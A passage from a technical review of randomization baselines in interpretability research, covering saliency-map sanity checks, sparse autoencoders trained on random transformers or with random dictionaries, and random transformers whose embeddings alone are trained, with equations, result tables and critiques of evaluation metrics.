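*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by averaging each map over several slightly altered inputs before comparing. Efficient MPRT measures the map's entropy, a measure of complexity, before and after randomizing the whole network, instead of comparing the maps directly. A rise in entropy counts in the method's favor. Guided backpropagation might pass this version for the wrong reason, since its map of a random network can show the whole photograph instead of just the outlines.

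*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the randomization test among its metrics, but researchers run it in very different ways. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the original top-down procedure and interprets low similarity between the maps before and after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Low similarity doesn't show this, since maps of pure noise would also differ. *LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, reports that average saliency fell after full randomization. This is weak evidence that the map's pattern was learned, because random weights can shrink gradients everywhere without changing their spatial pattern.

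*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random. Ten layers are a larger share of a shallow network than of a deep one, which makes it hard to compare models of different depths. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids two of the known problems by reporting results for full randomization and leaving out SSIM.

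*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's predictions, has one of the more informative randomization tests. It randomizes the model with five different seeds, then compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps and compares both with the input. If both kinds of map closely match the input, the method may be copying it. For each prediction, the paper shows the random map most similar to the trained one, which is the hardest case for the method.

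## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues found that the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers get about the same auto-interpretability scores as those trained on trained transformers. Other researchers have found large differences between the two using other measures.

### The training objective

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. An activation vector x is then roughly

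x = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists how strongly each feature is present, with nearly all entries at zero. The directions can't all be perpendicular, but in high dimensions they can come close. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 32 features are present with strength 1, measuring one of them with a dot product picks up interference of only about 0.09 from the other 31.

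The autoencoder has to work out D and z from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmark tests, give the basic version as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where h holds the latents and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_D are the autoencoder's estimates of the feature directions. Their length is fixed because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making h sparser.

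The TopK variant enforces sparsity directly:

h = TopK(W_E x + b_E).

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

Neither objective measures what the network does with x. An autoencoder will succeed on any data where a few directions can approximate each example, whether or not the network uses those directions. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, which could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time and reveal nothing about the network.

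The embeddings of an untrained transformer fit the superposition hypothesis very well. Each token has its own random direction, and exactly one of these is present at each position. An autoencoder for the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested has 262,144 latents, and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every token could have its own latent with more than 200,000 left over.

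### How a description gets its score

The auto-interpretability score depends on how well a judge can use the description to predict where the latent is active. The judge is usually the same language model that wrote the description. There are two common ways to set its task.

In detection scoring, the judge sees unmarked passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in every passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. In the false examples, the marked tokens are ones where the latent's activation is zero.

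Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. SAEBench uses detection and reports accuracy on 14 passages per latent: two with the latent's highest activations, two from a sample weighted by activation, and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "inactive" would get about ten of the 14 right, or 71%, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

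A latent that is active on only one token easily scores well under both methods. If the description is "the word *vegetables*", the judge only has to look for that word. The average score also counts every latent equally, so an autoencoder full of such latents will look very interpretable.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

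| Version | Layers | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As initialized | As initialized |
| Fully re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

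Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text, with 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream and k = 32. The smallest models had an autoencoder at every layer, the 1-billion-parameter model at every second layer, and the largest at every fourth. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and acted as the judge for 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder.

At every model size, the fuzzing scores of the three randomized versions were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Scores generally fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model. They rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as the autoencoders get larger. Vocabulary size may matter here, since the autoencoder for the smallest model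 has fewer latents (32,768) than the vocabulary has tokens, while the one for the 410-million-parameter model has more (65,536).

The paper plots average scores as curves. It also lists the individual scores of 16 randomly chosen latents for each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The table below averages these scores and an entropy measure that is close to zero when a latent is active on only one token.

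| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each score is an average over only eight latents, so it is uncertain by about 0.04. In this sample, the trained model scores about 0.09 higher than the randomized ones in the first half of the network and about 0.09 lower in the second half. Heap and colleagues also note that the trained model's scores seem to fall in its later layers. If the difference from a random network were used as a measure of learning, it would be negative for the later layers.

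The noise control helps explain why the randomized models score well without trained layers. It keeps the trained layers but scores no better than chance, and it lacks the consistent vector for each token that the randomized models have.

These results held when Heap and colleagues changed the autoencoders. On the 160-million-parameter model, they tried between 16 and 128 latents per dimension and two values of k. They also repeated part of the experiment with a billion training tokens and ran the smallest model with five random seeds.

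On the 1-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with only two latents per dimension and k = 4 were clearly worse at reconstruction than the others but had similar fuzzing scores. The fuzzing score therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a good autoencoder from a poor one, let alone a trained network from a random one.

A latent can even get a high score with a wrong description. In the fully re-randomized model, one latent is active on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez", but its description is "polite expressions of gratitude". Its score is 0.946. Another, in the model that kept its embeddings, is active on "unted", as in "haunted", but is described as responding to "ol". Its score is 0.926. If the judge receives several marked passages at once, it may simply detect the fragment they share.

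### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Scores for reconstruction were also broadly similar for random and trained models. One standard measure can't be used for this comparison, however. Loss recovered measures how well a language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. Suppose a trained model has a normal loss of 2.5, which rises to 2.9 with the reconstructions and to 10.5 with zeros. The score is then (10.5 − 2.9)/(10.5 − 2.5) = 7.6/8, or 95%.

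An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens, so its loss is about 10.8 whatever its activations are. The numerator and denominator of the fraction of loss recovered are therefore both close to zero. If the loss were 10.83 with the original activations, 10.82 with zeros in their place and 10.84 with the reconstructions, the autoencoder would "recover" 200% of the loss. Re-randomized models have the same problem, since their predictions are very poor with or without the autoencoder.

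Karvonen and colleagues got around this by comparing the model's output with its own normal output. Their score is

(KL_zero − KL_SAE) / KL_zero,

where KL_zero and KL_SAE measure how far the predictions move from normal with zeros and with the reconstructions. This is well defined for a random model. The autoencoders for a trained Pythia model scored much higher than those for its initialized version. Karvonen and colleagues say this was to be expected, because a random model's predictions leave little for a good reconstruction to improve.

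### Latents for single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the randomized models had simpler latents, and looked for a way to measure this. They took the passages used to write each description and added up the latent's activation on each token in the vocabulary. If p(t) is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σ p(t) log p(t).

It is zero when a latent is active on only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them.

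Entropy rises with depth in the trained models but tends to stay low throughout the randomized ones, as in the table. Many of the printed latents from randomized models, even near the top of the network, are easy to describe because they respond to a single word or fragment, such as "vegetables", "record", "&" or the "old" in "44-year-old". Of the 48 printed latents from randomized models, the 25 with an entropy below 0.1 have an average score of 0.90, and the other 23 average 0.81.

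Some latents in the trained model respond to many related tokens. One at layer 16 seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses (entropy 0.41, score 0.96). Another, at layer 20, responds to the first part of a celebrity's surname, such as "Jolie" or "Colman" (entropy 0.64, score 0.90). Identifying these tokens takes context, because a number alone doesn't show whether it is part of an address.

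Entropy has to be used together with the score, because entropy alone can't separate a trained model from noise. In layers 16 to 28, the printed latents have an average entropy of 0.52 in both the trained model and the noise control. Nine of the trained model's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4, with an average score of 0.80, while all 16 of the control's latents are above 0.4 but have an average score of only 0.49. None of the 48 latents from randomized models has an entropy above 0.37. In Heap and colleagues' plot of the full samples, too, only the trained model has latents with both high entropy and a high score.

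High entropy is only a rough sign that a latent is abstract. Entropy also rises when a latent responds to several unrelated words, and it ignores context, so a latent that was active on "bank" only in texts about rivers would have an entropy of zero. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly.

### Does the sparse structure come from the input?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why autoencoders do so well on random networks. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve this. If x = Dz + noise, multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

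Wx = WDz + W × noise.

Multiplying by W changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD, but leaves the list of active features z unchanged. A random W of reasonable width also roughly preserves the angles between the directions, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so an autoencoder should be able to find the new directions about as easily as the old ones.

This argument covers only matrix multiplication. To see what a nonlinear step does, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They compressed the three features into two dimensions, where the samples formed arms along the feature directions, and passed them through a random two-layer network with ReLU. The arms remained in the output, with fewer points between them.

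Those emptier gaps suggest the second explanation, that random layers make activations sparser or even create sparse structure where there was none. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present in each sample, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both through a random two-layer network, trained autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs, and measured how much variance each autoencoder reconstructed at a given sparsity.

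On the inputs, the autoencoders did much better with the artificial features than with noise, as expected, but the difference was much smaller on the outputs. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever their input.

The paper repeats the test on trained Pythia embeddings and on GloVe, word vectors trained on how often words occur together. For GloVe, the gap between word vectors and noise was smaller than for the artificial features, and both became easier to reconstruct after passing through the random network. This experiment used only one random seed, and the paper does not determine which explanation matters more.

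Reconstruction can become easier without the data being sparser. A random two-layer network also concentrates the variance of its outputs in fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress by almost any method. With ReLU, the outputs for different inputs also share a common part, which a single always-active latent could reproduce. Either effect might account for some of the improvement.

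The word-vector test also uses each word only once, so it leaves out repetition, which is probably important. At step 0, the embedding table is Gaussian noise, so a test of this kind would find no sparse structure in it. But in running text the same vectors recur, especially those of common tokens, and an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by giving each common token its own latent. This can't happen in the noise control, because no vector repeats.

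The two explanations may therefore apply to different results. Sparse structure that random layers create out of noise could improve reconstruction, but it wouldn't be tied to particular words, so it can't easily explain why the descriptions predict anything. The descriptions can be predictive only if the layers preserve which token they received. The noise control is some evidence for this, although its layers are trained. Its reconstruction errors also tended to grow with depth while those of the other versions shrank, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any stack of layers makes noise sparser.

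### A narrower claim in the second version

In the abstract of the paper's first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), Heap and colleagues described the latents of random and trained transformers as similarly interpretable. They revised the paper in January 2026, and its title is now about metrics that fail to distinguish random from trained transformers. In the new abstract, they say that the scores are similar "in many settings", and that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found features the network learned and uses. They still recommend routine random baselines, and now also recommend measuring how abstract the latents are.

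The new wording fits the evidence better. The token latents in a random network are real and often easy to describe, but a researcher learns little from them beyond what a list of the vocabulary would show. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the early replies from other interpretability researchers were similar. They accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

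Scoring latents without written descriptions probably wouldn't solve the problem, because a latent for a single token should still score well. Passages that all contain "vegetables" are easy to tell from other passages with or without a description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes such scores, which remove one source of error, the language model's choice of words.

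### Comparisons that do separate trained from random

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison before Heap and colleagues did. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and on a copy with random weights, and found the latents from the random copy much less interpretable. Many of the random copy's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Automated scores showed the difference less clearly.

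That fits the later results from Pythia. Latents that respond to a single token easily get high scores, so a random network can have a high average even though few of its other latents can be described. The difference between trained and random networks is clearer when people examine the latents that respond to several tokens.

Board games let researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders without a judge, because the exact position on the board is known. In 2024, Karvonen and another group of colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello from a list of earlier moves. They then checked how well the latents captured facts such as which piece stands on a given square. According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders did much better on trained networks than on random ones. A latent for a single token can't capture such facts, because whether a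 knight is on a certain square depends on the whole game so far.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a direct follow-up on ordinary language in *SAEBench*. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and of its untrained step-0 version, using 100 million tokens for each. Latents from the trained model had only slightly higher detection scores, and both sets scored far above the raw coordinates of the residual stream. This largely confirms Heap and colleagues' finding with a different scoring method and judge.

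Sparse probing, which tests latents against known labels, gave a clearer result. A researcher picks the few latents most closely related to a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and trains a probe on those alone. The trained model's latents did much better than the random model's. The random model's latents were far easier to describe than raw coordinates, but they did no better in probing, or even worse. Some of the gap between the two models comes from the activations, since a probe on the whole residual stream got 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one.

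Two other tests in the benchmark gave opposite answers. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as using gender to guess someone's profession, and checks whether switching off a few latents removes the cue. The trained model did much better. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's probe suffers. Here the random model did better, which Karvonen and colleagues put down to the lower starting accuracy of its probes. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later audited the benchmark and concluded that neither test should be used at its standard settings, so both results are best set aside. That leaves sparse probing as the better evidence, though Chanin found that the remaining metrics are noisier than people had assumed. (Networks aren't the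 only thing one can randomize, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders with randomly fixed parts nearly match ordinary ones on several of these metrics.)

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the connections between latents. They put one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, then measured how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly:

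J_ij = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j).

With k = 32, only 32 latents are active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these derivatives can differ from zero for any token. If most of them are tiny, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person might be able to follow the computation. The researchers then trained a new kind of autoencoder pair whose objective also includes a penalty,

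(λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|,

which encourages sparse connections.

At layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, connections were sparser in the trained network than in a re-randomized one. The difference was fairly small with ordinary autoencoders and much larger with the new kind. The result was the same in the smallest Pythia model. On the trained model, the new autoencoders' fuzzing scores were about the same as those of ordinary ones, so the change would not have been visible from fuzzing.

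There is no reason to expect a random network to have orderly connections between a few token latents and a few others, so this measure is closer to what people want to know about learned computation. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and the method handles only one MLP layer at a time. They compared the networks by counting derivatives above fixed thresholds, so the result is sensitive to the overall size of the derivatives, which can differ between trained and random weights even when the connections are equally sparse.

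## Random dictionaries applied to trained models

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize part of the sparse autoencoder, which isolates what training the autoencoder contributes. A good score from random directions is then evidence that the score doesn't depend on the autoencoder having found the right directions. It isn't evidence against the model, because the activations still contain whatever the model has learned.

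Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and concluded that good standard scores don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Their evidence is much stronger for some scores than others because their three baselines differ in how much they can still learn.

### Three partly random autoencoders

Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns both, while each baseline restricts one of them.

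- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder vectors throughout training and learns only when each latent should be active.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder vectors and learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random decoder vectors and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Its encoder learns freely.

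Korznikov and colleagues trained all of these on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The autoencoders had 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The auto-interpretability score here is the judge's accuracy on 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would give 0.50. Sparse probing used the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would again give 0.50.

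The causal editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma with about 160 active latents per token. Where there are two numbers, they are for BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which choose the active latents differently. The auto-interpretability results are for BatchTopK.

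| Version | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.58 | shown only in a chart | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.61 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

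The paper's abstract draws on two different baselines when it says that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders, but was far behind on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72, but was six points behind on probing with BatchTopK.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions at random, but with the same covariance as real activations, so the draws favoured directions in which the model's activations vary most. When they drew directions uniformly instead, explained variance for BatchTopK fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

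Across both models, the fully trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

A soft-frozen decoder vector sounds nearly random, but it has a lot of room to learn. If w₀ is its starting direction and w its final one, both of length 1, then at the limit

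w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 u,

where u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to w₀ (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training can point u in any direction within the other 2,303 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any given feature. A soft-frozen vector can raise that to about 0.6.

The sum of several latents can align more closely with a feature than any one of them can alone. If four latents all turn towards the same feature, their learned parts add up while their random parts partly cancel, and the cosine between their sum and the feature is about 0.83. With 16 latents it is 0.95. An autoencoder with 160 active latents per token might well use such combinations, though Korznikov and colleagues didn't test for this.

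Korznikov and colleagues support their reading by calculating that a given feature has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature, but it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6 with one, which is far higher than chance would produce.

Further tests with stricter limits suggest that even a small learned part matters. All rows below are for BatchTopK on layer 12, with starting directions drawn uniformly.

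| Minimum cosine with the start | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing a learned part of length 0.31 closes more than 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the fully trained one, and about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because the decoder vectors of an ordinary autoencoder had moved little after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suggest that autoencoders mostly learn to use nearly random directions efficiently. The table is at least as consistent with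 much of the useful learning coming from small movements of the decoder vectors.

### Which conclusions survive

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders are both paired with trained encoders, so a latent can learn to respond to, for example, mentions of deadlines even if its decoder vector points in an arbitrary direction. Good scores on these two measures therefore don't show that random latents are interpretable.

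The frozen encoder is the better null model here. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. So the score did distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, although almost a third of the random ones were fairly easy to describe. Some had descriptions that sounded abstract, but Korznikov and colleagues chose these examples from the top-scoring latents.

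Sparse probing with one latent is a weaker test. The frozen encoder kept over 60% of the fully trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance, and the frozen decoder kept almost 90%. The frozen decoder scored only 0.03 lower than the fully trained autoencoder, and Chanin estimated that two single runs of this test on the same layer of Gemma must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The differences were clearer with five latents per concept: the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.85, the frozen decoder 0.80, the frozen encoder 0.73 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.72.

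On causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore close to that of an edit with no effect. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so similar scores across versions there mainly show that none of them could edit the facts well.

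Without a random baseline, a good score on one of these measures is weak evidence that individual latents correspond to features of the model. The results don't support the stronger claim that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### The best of many random directions

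Korznikov and colleagues explain the probing results by the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. The test then picks those out. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give a typical selection rule, which keeps the latents with the largest values of

|average activation on positive examples − average activation on negative examples|.

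We can estimate how much this selection helps. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction that best separates two classes, but the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Suppose the ideal direction separates the classes almost perfectly and the remaining variation is equal in all directions. A typical random direction would then classify about 53% of examples correctly, and the best one about 64%. The frozen encoder also scored 0.64, but the match is partly luck because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they varied in only 100 directions, and equally in each, the best cosine would be about 0.4.

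Increasing the number of latents from 1,000 random directions to 73,728 raises the best cosine by only about a third. The chosen direction still matches the concept poorly, so it can be useful to a classifier without being the direction in which the model represents the concept.

The researchers scored 200 latents drawn at random, so selection can't explain a high average auto-interpretability score, though it can make individual latents look more interpretable than they are. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the top-activating examples for a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. The few passages in a large body of text that point furthest in any one direction are likely to resemble one another.

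Sparse probing may still be useful for comparing autoencoders. Chanin tested it on artificial data with known features, where its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the autoencoders recovered the features they had room for. But a good probing score doesn't imply a practical advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding probes on autoencoder latents to a set of ordinary probes slightly reduced performance on 113 classification tasks.

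### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each sample. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, then checked whether its decoder vectors matched the true directions.

When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. (A Matryoshka autoencoder learns nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activations by itself.) For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

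In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

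The artificial data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be equally crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Crowding makes it hard to tell which features are present. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, if each feature were measured with a simple dot product, several dozen absent features would look as strong as a typical present one.

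Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on the *SynthSAEBench* data. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other types of autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders did worst in this test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they recovered features best, despite their poor reconstructions. The two groups used different measures and training settings, so the type of autoencoder alone may not explain the low recovery.

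The studies do agree that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reconstructs well by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. TopK's advantage on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

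### Random dictionaries as a control

A random dictionary can also support a finding that is about the activations rather than particular latents. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on example answers changes Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They linked latents in layer 14 to the latents in layer 22 that tend to be active with them, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and measured how many links two versions of the model share.

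With a trained dictionary, the original and fine-tuned models had an overlap of 0.937, while pairs of models from separate reinforcement-learning runs had an average overlap of 0.963. The difference was 15.9 times the standard deviation across those pairs. Chen and colleagues then replaced the trained dictionary with 32,768 random directions and kept about 50 active per token, as before. All the overlaps fell, but the overlap between the original and fine-tuned models was still 16.4 standard deviations below the average for the reinforcement-learning pairs.

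The change therefore doesn't depend on what the trained dictionary learned, although Chen and colleagues need trained latents to interpret it and say that the weakened links often involve boilerplate text. They used only one random dictionary, so others might give a smaller difference.

In other applications, trained dictionaries do better. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one, each with 131,072 latents, and gave rare latents more weight in both. On three biomedical matching tasks, the trained encoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random encoder scored lower than the raw activations.

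*SAE-Audit* (2026) used latents to predict properties of clinical trials from their protocols. For sample size, an automatic procedure selected 107 trained latents but 408 random directions, and the trained latents did better when 107 of each were compared. These tasks combine many latents, so one lucky direction helps less than it does in sparse probing with a single latent.

Instead of training a dictionary on activations, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one from a trained model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into predictions of the next token. The dictionary's above-chance accuracy on sparse probing was 92% to 100% of a trained autoencoder's. It is not random, since the model learned the matrix, but the result suggests that much of what sparse probing measures is available without training an autoencoder.

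Random controls can also bias a comparison in either direction. In the symbolic-matching study, both encoders had about 125 active latents on average, but the random one had a median of 50, and 11% of its latents were never active on the sample used to set its threshold. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a different problem with experiments that push a model's activations along a latent's direction. A uniformly random direction may take the activations outside their normal range and disrupt the model for that reason alone. The study therefore adds a control that pushes the activations by the same amount, at the same tokens, along the directions of 20 other latents from the same autoencoder.

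## Random transformers that solve tasks with only their embeddings trained

In most of the experiments so far, the random network stayed fixed and only the tool reading it learned from data. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained part of the transformer itself. They froze every attention and MLP weight at its random starting value and trained only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (one vector for each place in the sequence, added to the token's own vector) and the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions.

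Some of these transformers could add ten-digit numbers perfectly. Zhong and Andreas concluded that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before training. This is true only in a weak sense, because the trained vectors determine which computation the random layers perform.

### Four small tasks

The main experiments used transformers with two layers.

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. The model trained on 95% of the 39,601 possible pairs and was tested on the rest.
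- **Associative recall:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to one of the markers.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written with their digits in reverse order.
- **Bracket matching:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random initializations. The LSTM was fully trained.

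| Task (accuracy, %) | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1.3 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Associative recall | 7.5 | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Decimal addition | 26.6 | 67.5 | 100 | 100 | 53.0 |
| Bracket matching | 87.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 |

Transformers with random layers need to be far wider than fully trained ones. At width 16, a fully trained transformer did modular addition almost perfectly, while one with random layers almost always gave the wrong answer.

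Bracket matching is the least informative of the four tasks. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained model's 92.3% score to poorly chosen training settings. They also tested a transformer of width 512 whose attention simply added up all the tokens so far. It scored 97.3% on bracket matching, but only 17.7% on recall and 26.4% on decimal addition.

### Which embeddings matter

Zhong and Andreas then trained only some of the three sets of vectors, again at width 1,024.

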